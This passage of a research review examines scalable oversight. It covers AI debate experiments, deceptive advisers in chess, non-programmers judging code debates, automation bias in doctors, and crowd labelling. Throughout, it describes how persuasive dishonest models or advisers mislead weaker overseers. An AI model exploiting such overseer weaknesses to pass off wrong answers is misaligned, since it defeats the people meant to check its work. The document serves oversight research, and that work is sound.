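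Most early experiments could not test whether debate helps untrained judges assess expert-level work, because they gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. An honest debater can close that information gap by quoting the text.

### People judging debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed judgements from 507 people on Prolific. Participants had to have English as their first language and a good record on the platform, but the researchers did not test their knowledge of science. The questions covered ten topics, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Each question paired a true statement with a false one.

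Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans had or had not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. Then they chose between two specific ones, such as that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it had funded research into them and given up. Some participants said how confident they were, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. The researchers asked everyone not to look anything up.

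| What participants did | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 51% | 58% | – |
| Questioned one model | 51% | 49% | – |

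The paper's main result is the 16-point gain in the first row, where 19 of the 92 people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. People in the next two rows also answered again straight after reading a debate, but they gained only 11 and 4 points. Accuracy across the three groups, 324 people in total, rose from about 48% to 59%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect. That gain is unlikely to be chance, since 58 people moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it.

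Discussion afterwards added little, but combining separate verdicts looked more promising. When the researchers put judges of the same debate into groups of three and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

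The people who questioned one model changed their minds a great deal, but about as many moved to the wrong answer as to the right one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73. It is hard to say how much better debate was, because this group happened to include more people who already held the right general belief. After the session, the 92 people in the first row were nine points more accurate than the 80 who had questioned one model, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

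Debate helped most when people started with a false general belief, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%. Among people whose general belief was true, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Most people who started with a misconception still gave the wrong answer after reading a good argument against it.

The participants were certainly not experts, but the knowledge they lacked was mostly factual. Anyone who learns that Concorde carried passengers can see which statement about supersonic flight is more plausible, without knowing any aeronautics. Another question was about how many quantum computers the consultancy McKinsey expected to exist by 2030, which a quantum physicist might not know either. No experts took the test, so there is no way to calculate the share of the gap closed. Nor did experts check the statements, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. One general statement, that nobody has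 yet 3D-printed human organs, counts as false, but some specialists might defend it, depending on what they count as an organ.

The study therefore tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken or uncertain beliefs about unfamiliar facts. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), was more clearly about belief because it recruited people for their mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Both results are encouraging for overseers who start out wrong, but they don't show what happens when the judge cannot follow the decisive argument.

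### Non-programmers judging debates about code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports an attempt to test debate with a large gap in expertise. Researchers at New York University hired five judges who could not program. Each question showed them a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs. Either two models argued for different outputs, or one model argued for an output the researchers had picked at random. The judges could question the models and search the web.

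The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten sessions with a single model. The first used fairly easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, and the judges were right in eight debates and all ten single-model sessions. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, and the judges were right in eight debates and nine single-model sessions.

The researchers took these high scores as a sign that the experiment had not worked. They wanted to imitate an AI that could exploit a layperson's ignorance, so a dishonest model with no opponent should have fooled the judges often, but it almost never did. Judges could distrust some of the arguments without knowing Python. GPT-4 Turbo defended one wrong answer by claiming that "Hello world" met, in an abstract, metaphorical way, a condition about sentences starting with "I". In the second pilot, a model claimed that 14 is less than 5.

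Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy problems it sometimes switched to the right answer. This happened less on harder problems, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them. With 20 sessions of each kind, the difference between 16 correct verdicts in debates and 19 with a single model is very weak evidence about debate. The researchers dropped the project in that form and thought it would need models trained to deceive persuasively.

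Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were about the same function, which shows what a better test might look like. The function takes two numbers, in this case 8 and 3. It writes down the remainder when 8 is divided by 3, subtracts 3 from the 8, and repeats this until nothing is left:

8 → remainder 2

5 → remainder 2

2 → remainder 2

The output is 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 written in base 3. A function that converts numbers to base 3 would look almost identical, except that it would divide by 3 at each step instead of subtracting. Someone who knew a little programming might mistake this function for the usual conversion and choose 22. An honest debater could narrow the dispute to whether "-=" means subtract or divide, which a non-programmer could look up.

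The judges rarely looked anything up, however, averaging about two searches per session. Several times they searched only for a variable's name, which means nothing outside its function. This worried the researchers, because a competent liar could invent consistent but false rules for Python, and only an outside source would expose them. One reader of the post suggested that judges ask both models what to search for. One suggestion would then be honest, though the judges would have to work out which one.

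### Advice from stronger chess players

Chess ratings make it possible to put a number on the gap between a judge and the people giving advice. If two players' ratings differ by *d*, the weaker player can expect to win this share of the points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

In *Deception Chess*, a player rated roughly 800–900 took advice from three people, the strongest of whom were rated about 1500–1600. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. With a rating gap of 700 points, the player could expect to win about 2% of the points against the strongest advisers. The opponent was a chess program that the organiser estimated at 1200–1300, against which the player could expect to win about 9% of the points without advice.

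The player won, but was 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The player had compared the suggested moves instead of trying to work out who was lying, and found comparing them much easier than thinking of good moves. This supports the hope that people can judge work they could not have produced.

Luck also helped. The honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a bad mistake. One of the deceivers thought the move was excellent and made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved the game. The deceivers had also spent the first half of the game giving mostly good advice to win the player's trust, and the program collapsed before one of them had a real chance to exploit that trust.

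The organiser then ran a second game with a wider skill gap, in which advisers rated about 1900 helped a newcomer to chess. The newcomer lost. Running short of time, he followed a deceiver's advice to capture a rook while the honest adviser was calling it a horrible blunder. Afterwards he was sure this deceiver had been lying, and he identified the other once he learned there were two. The player in the first game had won despite misjudging the advisers.

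The second game also showed how narrowing can fail. The newcomer could not follow a line of play for more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one struggled to use these better than the others did. Confusion over chess notation and a shortage of time contributed to the loss, and two games are only anecdotal evidence. But debate could plausibly have the same problem in any field where the proof that a choice is bad lies several steps ahead.

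### Breaking a request into small choices

Laypeople may also need help saying what they want before there is any work to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* addresses this problem in software development. The user types a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. The system divides the job into five parts, including core functions, business rules and design, and divides these into smaller topics. On each topic, it asks the user to pick or rank a few options, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises each set of answers, revises the remaining questions to fit, and then writes the requirements document.

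The researchers had a separate model score documents by the share of the user's intended requirements that they met. Across 37 requests, the method raised GPT-5's score from 50% with ordinary conversation to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 36% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 57% to 62%.

Almost all of the "users" were a language model playing a non-expert, with the full list of intended requirements in its instructions. A real customer has no such list and may find out what they want only when they see the options. The researchers also hired one non-expert to work through ten cases using requirements the researchers supplied, and the documents matched these requirements better as the person answered more questions. This is promising, but it doesn't justify calling the documents "expert-level", as the paper does, because no expert wrote any for comparison and even the best average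 score left a third of the requirements unmet.

Small choices are easier for a layperson only if each makes sense without the others. Someone might choose to let customers delete their accounts, and later to keep every order for ten years, without noticing that the two can conflict. Answering "don't know" is more honest than guessing, but it leaves the decision to the model. The researchers also warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work.

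### Weak models in place of laypeople

Using a weaker AI model as the judge is cheap and quick. Carro and colleagues could analyse more than 75,000 verdicts from models, compared with 507 from people. Model judges would be very useful if their verdicts predicted laypeople's.

AI judges stood in for people fairly well in one experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) hid a text from the judges and found that debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both groups, from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. When a single model argued instead, however, people reached 78% and AI judges only 54%, so experimenters who had used only AI judges would have greatly underestimated how well people do without a debate.

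The AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were a poor match for its human judges. The larger models got about 85–93% of the questions right before reading anything, because they already knew most of the facts, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 47%. Despite the paper's title, the larger models were still far more accurate than people after the debate.

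The researchers also tried to make models more like people by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief went from 13% to 8% after debate, whereas people with false beliefs went from 20% to 44%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points overall under the same kind of instruction, about as much as people did, so the title is too sweeping here as well. The instructions told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

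In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposed solutions to code and logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no benefit from debate with weaker models.

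Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing of critic and judge where it failed, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead.

A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, extended the experiments to mathematics and found a benefit in five of eight pairings. But even a judge that benefited did much worse when the critic was wrong. Its recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) fell from 0.88 to 0.47. The researchers concluded that judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic, which would explain the benefit as deference to a different model.

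Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement, so the benefit did not come from narrowing a dispute step by step, which the theory of debate relies on. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that because the critic was free to agree, the setup was closer to an assisted grader than to a real debate. The researchers accepted that it was not adversarial and said they also wanted to test an adversarial version.

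Weak models and laypeople also make different mistakes. When the weakest judges in these experiments did check an argument, they made elementary arithmetic errors. A layperson with a calculator would avoid these, but might not know what a line of code means, which even a small model usually knows. A weak model is therefore a better stand-in for an overseer who lacks the AI's reasoning ability than for one who reasons well but lacks knowledge. The New York University researchers considered using an automated judge, but recognized that it would have to imitate a smart person who knows nothing about programming, and that the better a model is at judging, the more likely it is to know the answer already.

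Researchers could check a proposed stand-in by giving it and a group of laypeople the same debates. The same arguments should fool both, since two judges can have equal scores but fail on different questions. The simulated patients in the trial by Bean and colleagues would have failed this check, because the scenarios they found hard did not match those that real people found hard.

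## Experts from other fields, partly trained overseers and true laypeople

A chemist and a shop assistant might get the same low score on a molecular biology exam, but they would probably oversee a biology model differently. The chemist has general research skills, such as designing experiments and knowing how they tend to go wrong. She also knows some relevant chemistry, such as how acidity affects a reaction, and recognises much of the vocabulary. She may be more aware of her own limits in biology because she has heard outsiders make confident mistakes about chemistry.

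GPQA's outsiders probably had all of these advantages to some degree, yet they scored only nine points above chance, so a low score doesn't show that someone is a layperson. Psychologists have studied which parts of an expert's skill carry over to other fields.

### A farming problem for political scientists and chemists

*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes a 1983 study in which Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to increase crop production after several poor years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other areas such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

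Both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few general solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. For example, a chemist might have suggested more fertiliser and better tractors without first asking why farms were not using what they had. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

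A specialist in Latin America could therefore approach the problem like an expert but not argue for a solution like one. The chemists' scientific training did not visibly help with either. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them here. That possibility would matter to a psychologist, but a skill does not help an overseer who cannot use it in the field.

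The undergraduates must have picked up some vocabulary from their course, yet they did no better than the chemists. This is only weak evidence that vocabulary alone helps little, because the undergraduates also had far less research experience. The study also asked people to produce solutions, and a chemist might recognise a good argument about Soviet farming without being able to make one.

### Designing experiments outside one's own speciality

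Fixing a country's agriculture is far from a chemist's usual work, so a fairer test would give scientists a task closer to their own. Schraagen (1989), in *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems*, asked 11 people to design an experiment on whether drinkers can identify cola brands by taste. None of them had experimented on taste. Five had between almost three and more than ten years of experience designing experiments in other areas, and six had never designed one.

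Schraagen counted how many of 71 points about good experimental design each person mentioned. The experienced group averaged 17 and the novices 8. One experienced participant, a physicist, mentioned 15, more than any novice. Skill in designing experiments can apparently carry over even from physics to psychology, although this conclusion rests on one person.

Schunn and Anderson also describe a 1993 study in which Schraagen added specialists in sensory psychology. Psychology professors from other areas worked as methodically as the specialists, but other specialists rated their designs much worse. The designs were logical but had practical problems that made them unlikely to work. An overseer from another area of psychology might approve a model's plan for a taste test because its logic was sound, without realising that the aftertaste of one cola would affect the taste of the next.

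Schunn and Anderson separated research skill from knowledge of the subject in more detail. Their participants had to explain why people remember things better when they spread out their study, which is called the spacing effect. Four were professors who studied memory, six were professors of social or developmental psychology, and 30 were undergraduates. All of them had up to 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer that simulated the results.

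The researchers gave everyone two possible explanations. One was that spread-out study links a memory to more varied surroundings, so at least some are more likely to match those at the test. The other was that the mind keeps a memory longer if the information has come up at longer intervals.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
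|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking three basic rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Correct conclusions about the effect of each variable | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment that was far too easy or too hard to be useful | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

Both groups of professors designed experiments to test the theories and judged the theories by the results. More than a third of the undergraduates based their conclusion about at least one theory purely on opinion, despite having just collected data. Students with higher maths scores did only slightly better than other students across all the general skills, so the professors' advantage was probably not just due to intelligence.

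Knowledge of memory research carried over much less well, even between psychologists. The memory researchers always tested people after delays similar to the gaps between study sessions, which mattered according to the second theory, but the other psychologists often did not. All four memory researchers rejected the theory about surroundings, which the simulation contradicted, but far fewer of the other participants did. The social and developmental psychologists often missed one of the main conclusions even though they had used sound methods.

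The undergraduates were more likely than the professors to accept the second theory, which the simulation broadly followed. The professors had noticed results that did not fit it. The undergraduates would have scored higher on a multiple-choice test with that theory as its reference answer, because they overlooked those results.

These results come from only ten professors, all of them psychologists, and a chemist who judges biology is working further outside their own field. Participants could also correct their ideas by running another experiment, whereas someone judging a model's finished answer often cannot.

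### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested how training affects people's ability to reject a bad answer, a task closer to oversight. The two best-known of these studies concern AI, but they are older, and neither used a language model or even a real diagnostic system.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor saw eight cases with diagnostic advice, and the advice was wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI.

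| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |

When the advice was wrong, radiologists reached the right diagnosis about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 38%. If only a right diagnosis counts as rejecting the advice, training helped, but radiologists still missed about half of the errors.

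Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a gullible doctor. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would fail both times and 25% would succeed both times, which is close to what happened. The study also had no group without advice, so we can't tell from it how many of the mistakes the advice caused.

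Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not affect their diagnoses. An overseer who says they distrust AI may therefore rely on it as much as anyone else.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which served to establish its credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

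| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists scored almost the same when the AI's suggestions were right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the least experienced radiologists would have scored about 77% overall and the most experienced about 80%. Reporting only those scores would hide that the most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right when the AI was wrong.

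According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings than the others, but this awareness of their limits does not seem to have protected them from automation bias. People who know they might be wrong have a reason to ask for help, and if the only help available is the AI's suggestion, their doubt can also lead them to follow it.

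A smaller study of brain scans found a larger effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 scans unremarkable on their own, but only 7 of 30 when an AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the false mark. The study had only nine readers, so a few unusual people could account for much of this difference.

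Explanations may help doctors who have only part of a specialist's training. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors correct advice, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 points for doctors who were not radiologists. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. The two gains are too close to show that one group benefited more. Because the advice was always right, the study did not test whether a mark in the wrong place would make bad advice more convincing.

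### Newer studies with language models

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training to become radiologists. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. They read 15 written case reports that ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either reasonable or deliberately misleading.

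When the estimate was misleading, early-stage residents' rate of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77% to 45%, while advanced residents' rate went from 91% to 89%. In cases of cancer, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

The early-stage residents did have some doubts about the misleading estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the good ones. The advanced residents' medians were 1 and 5. A few years of training seem to help residents firmly reject misleading estimates that they would earlier only have doubted.

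The advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. One likely reason is that the residents worked from written descriptions of the findings. A resident could see that "irregular mass with unclear edges" didn't match a 10% risk estimate, without having to notice the mass on an image. Overseers may catch a model's mistakes more easily if someone reliable has described the evidence in words.

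Neurologists who don't specialise in nerve disease are a good example of overseers with related expertise. *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* (2026) compared them with specialists before and after both groups saw ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses. The non-specialists changed 21.8% of their answers, and the specialists changed 9.1%. The non-specialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose only from 63% to 65.4%, so most of their changes did not correct a wrong diagnosis.

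They gained more when the researchers also counted their lists of alternative diagnoses. ChatGPT's output raised their accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%. The specialists had scored 90.2% without help, so the output closed about 31% of the gap.

General medical training does not guarantee that a doctor will use a model well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. Members of the public had a similar problem in the trial by Bean and colleagues, but the doctors' difficulty is very unlikely to have come from not knowing which symptoms mattered.

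Using AI well may be a separate skill that neither medical school nor a research career teaches. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they receive training in AI.

### Using specialists to rule out wrong answers

In these studies, each overseer judges a whole answer. The October 2025 paper *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking specialists only about the part they know and using their replies to estimate a model's accuracy.

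Suppose a model diagnoses patients with chest pain, and the cause is always in the heart, the lungs, the digestive system or the muscles. There is one specialist for each. For every patient, the researchers choose one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the cause is in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" only rules out one option. Even then, the researchers can check whether the model chose the option that was ruled out.

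Counting how often the model avoids the ruled-out option would make it look too good. When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random. The "no" therefore exposes only a third of the model's mistakes. If K is the number of options and q is the share of "no" cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out option, the correction is:

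estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If the specialists say "no" for 300 patients, and the model chose the ruled-out option for 30 of them, q is 0.9. The estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. The 30 exposed mistakes imply about 90 in total.

Each "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the researchers need more of them. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with 5 points for 300 full answers. The number of "no" answers needed to match one full answer, where A is the model's true accuracy, is:

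1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

This is about 3.9 for the chest-pain model. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71, which would take a great deal of specialist time if each answer took ten minutes.

The method worked as expected on existing tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the average estimate from 300 "no" answers was 77%, and the model's score on the full test was 78%. Single estimates had a standard deviation of about 8 points, but combining full answers with more "no" answers reduced this to under 2 points. The researchers also used "no" answers to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. They calculated the guiding score in two ways and reported whichever worked better, so the comparison somewhat favours their systems.

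The researchers generated the "no" answers from the tests' answer keys instead of asking specialists, so they tested only the arithmetic. Real specialists sometimes fail to recognise a disease in their own field. If each of the four missed 10% of these cases, about 3% of the "no" answers would rule out the correct diagnosis. The correction triples that error rate, so a perfect model would appear to be about 90% accurate.

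According to the paper, specialists may be biased or unsure, and their fields may overlap. For example, two specialists could both answer "yes" for a blood clot that travels to the lungs and strains the heart. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. It estimates how often a model is wrong but doesn't find most of the individual mistakes.

It could still be useful for AI whose work spans more fields than any person knows, as long as each specialist is still reliable in one of them. If the AI is also better than cardiologists at recognising heart disease, the cardiologist's "no" is no longer a safe standard for judging it.

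### Choosing overseers and checking what they know

A researcher who recruits "non-experts" is choosing which future overseers the experiment will represent.

| Overseer | What they usually bring | Whose position they resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Everyday knowledge and reasoning | A member of the public who relies on AI advice, or anyone facing ideas that are entirely new to them |
| Trainee | Vocabulary, basic facts and some common mistakes to look for | A junior professional who checks AI in their own field |
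| Adjacent-field expert | Research skill and some neighbouring knowledge | A scientist on a safety team who reviews work outside their speciality |
| Specialist in one part of the task | Reliable judgement of that part | A member of a team overseeing work that no one person understands |

AI developers would probably have trained researchers oversee their most capable systems, so adjacent-field experts are the more realistic stand-ins. Laypeople are a harder test, but they may fail for reasons that would not affect a scientist, such as not knowing what a control group is for. An adjacent-field expert is more likely to fail as the psychologists in the cola study did, by approving something logical that will not work. Researchers who can recruit only one group should choose the one whose likely mistakes they most want to learn about.

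Job titles are a poor guide to what participants know. Bowman and colleagues had to exclude people who turned out to know too much, and Recchia and colleagues found that reported experience in law or medicine did not clearly improve results. Testing people on the subject before they see the model is better, and asking them to explain a few answers helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Researchers should also classify people separately for each subject.

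Excluding the high scorers can create a false improvement, much as selecting test questions by people's scores can. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and researchers keep only those who score 10 or less on a 20-question screening test. The people they keep will average 42.5% on that test but 50% on new questions, so even useless help would appear to raise their accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this by setting the cut-off in advance and measuring unassisted accuracy on a separate set of questions.

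Researchers should also report each group's results separately and recruit enough people in each to compare them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 75% of the 97 participants gave kidney medicine as their speciality, so an overall average would mostly reflect specialists' results. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) tested 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors and found no significant difference in how much the two groups gained from using a model. The paper cautions that the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and that the result does not show equal benefit.

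The word "non-expert" makes it easy to overgeneralize such findings. The "non-task experts" who did better with marked X-rays were qualified doctors who often read chest X-rays at work. Patients looking at their own X-rays might not know what a healthy lung looks like, and the study did not test whether a mark would help them.

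## Comparisons of crowdworker and expert labels

Machine-learning researchers need many labelled examples, such as eye photographs marked healthy or diseased. Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have often tested whether crowdworkers can do the labelling instead, by giving both groups the same items and comparing their answers. In most of these studies, no model gives the labellers a persuasive explanation that could help or mislead them, so the results show how well laypeople judge expert material by themselves. The main drawback is that labellers usually choose from a few fixed categories, which is easier than judging a long answer.

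### Averaging ratings from non-experts

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, crowdworkers rated how much anger, fear, joy and other emotions they found in 100 news headlines.

A single crowdworker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for a single expert's. Averaging the ratings of four crowdworkers raised the correlation to 0.59. All 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

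Matching one expert took two crowdworkers in rating anger and nine in rating surprise, and for fear even ten fell slightly short. Matching one expert was a fairly low standard, because the experts did not agree very closely with each other, and averaging several experts would have improved their ratings too.

On another task, crowdworkers read passages containing the word "president" and chose between three meanings, such as the head of a company or the head of a country. The majority vote of ten crowdworkers matched the experts' answer on all but one of 177 passages. The experts had mislabeled that passage, marking the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

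These tasks suited laypeople well. Snow and colleagues picked them partly because they seemed natural and easy to learn. Almost any fluent reader can recognise a sad headline, and the crowdworkers needed no information beyond what they were shown. The experts probably had more practice at labelling but little relevant knowledge that the crowdworkers lacked. Crowdworkers also tended to make different mistakes from one another, so averaging their labels could cancel out many of the errors.

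### When a majority vote makes things worse

Suppose that five people label an item as true or false. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are. There are ten ways for exactly three to be right, five ways for exactly four, and one way for all five:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. But suppose the item asks whether antibiotics cure colds, and a common misconception gives each person only a 40% chance of being right. The same calculation then gives the majority a 32% chance. Adding more people makes this worse. With 25 labellers, the majority would be right 15% of the time on this item, compared with 98% on the first kind.

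Most sets of items will include both kinds. If 80% of the items are of the first kind and 20% are of the second, a single labeller will score 64% and a majority of five will score 73%. The majority of a very large crowd will score 80%, because it will get every item of the first kind right and every item of the second kind wrong. Adding labellers therefore removes scattered mistakes but doesn't correct the mistakes that most labellers share.

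### What agreement scores cannot detect

Researchers often have no reference answers, so they measure how well labellers agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For example, if two people mark scans as healthy or diseased, each is right 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of the scans. If half the scans show disease, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.64. If only 5% of the scans show disease, both people will mark most scans healthy. Chance agreement is then about 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25, although both people are as accurate as before. Kappas from different tasks are therefore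 hard to compare.

Kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement, which is the more serious problem for oversight. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. A group of laypeople with the same misconception could also have a high kappa.

A more sophisticated method estimates how reliable each labeller is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where different doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method can start from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses this guess to estimate how often each person mistakes one category for another, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both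 steps until the estimates barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the method overrules the majority. In medical terms, suppose that 20% of eye photographs show disease and that three people have these habits:

| Labeller | Says "diseased" when the eye is diseased | Says "diseased" when the eye is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

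A and B call a photograph diseased, and C calls it healthy. To compare the two possibilities, multiply how common each one is by the chance that it would produce these three answers:

diseased: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

healthy: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of disease is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three people reported it. The probability is this low because disease is uncommon, A and B often raise false alarms, and C rarely misses a diseased eye.

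The Dawid–Skene model handles careless and biased individuals well, but it assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose that one eye specialist and nine laypeople label the photographs, and all nine laypeople mistake the same harmless variation for disease. The model will probably classify these eyes as diseased and estimate that the specialist often misses disease. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model fails similarly when too many labellers deliberately give wrong answers, because it cannot then separate truth from lies.

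A few expert answers can correct for crowdworkers' errors. Snow and colleagues used expert-labelled examples to measure each crowdworker's error rates, then weighted the votes accordingly. This raised accuracy by about four points on a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another. In a sandwiching experiment, however, this method would break the rule that experts give no help before the final scoring.

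### Crowds reading eye photographs

Voting went wrong in a real case involving medical images. In *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features of Glaucomatous Optic Neuropathy*, Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2015) showed crowdworkers 127 photographs of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Experts had judged 54 to have signs of glaucoma and 73 to be normal. The crowdworkers read a short description, saw four example images, and decided whether each photograph had suspicious features that called for a specialist. Each photograph received 20 votes.

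The researchers ran the experiment twice with anyone who wanted to take part and twice with people with a good record on the platform. In all four runs, the majority correctly identified every photograph with signs of glaucoma. They also called most of the normal ones abnormal. The overall percentages below are calculated from the study's figures for the two kinds of photograph.

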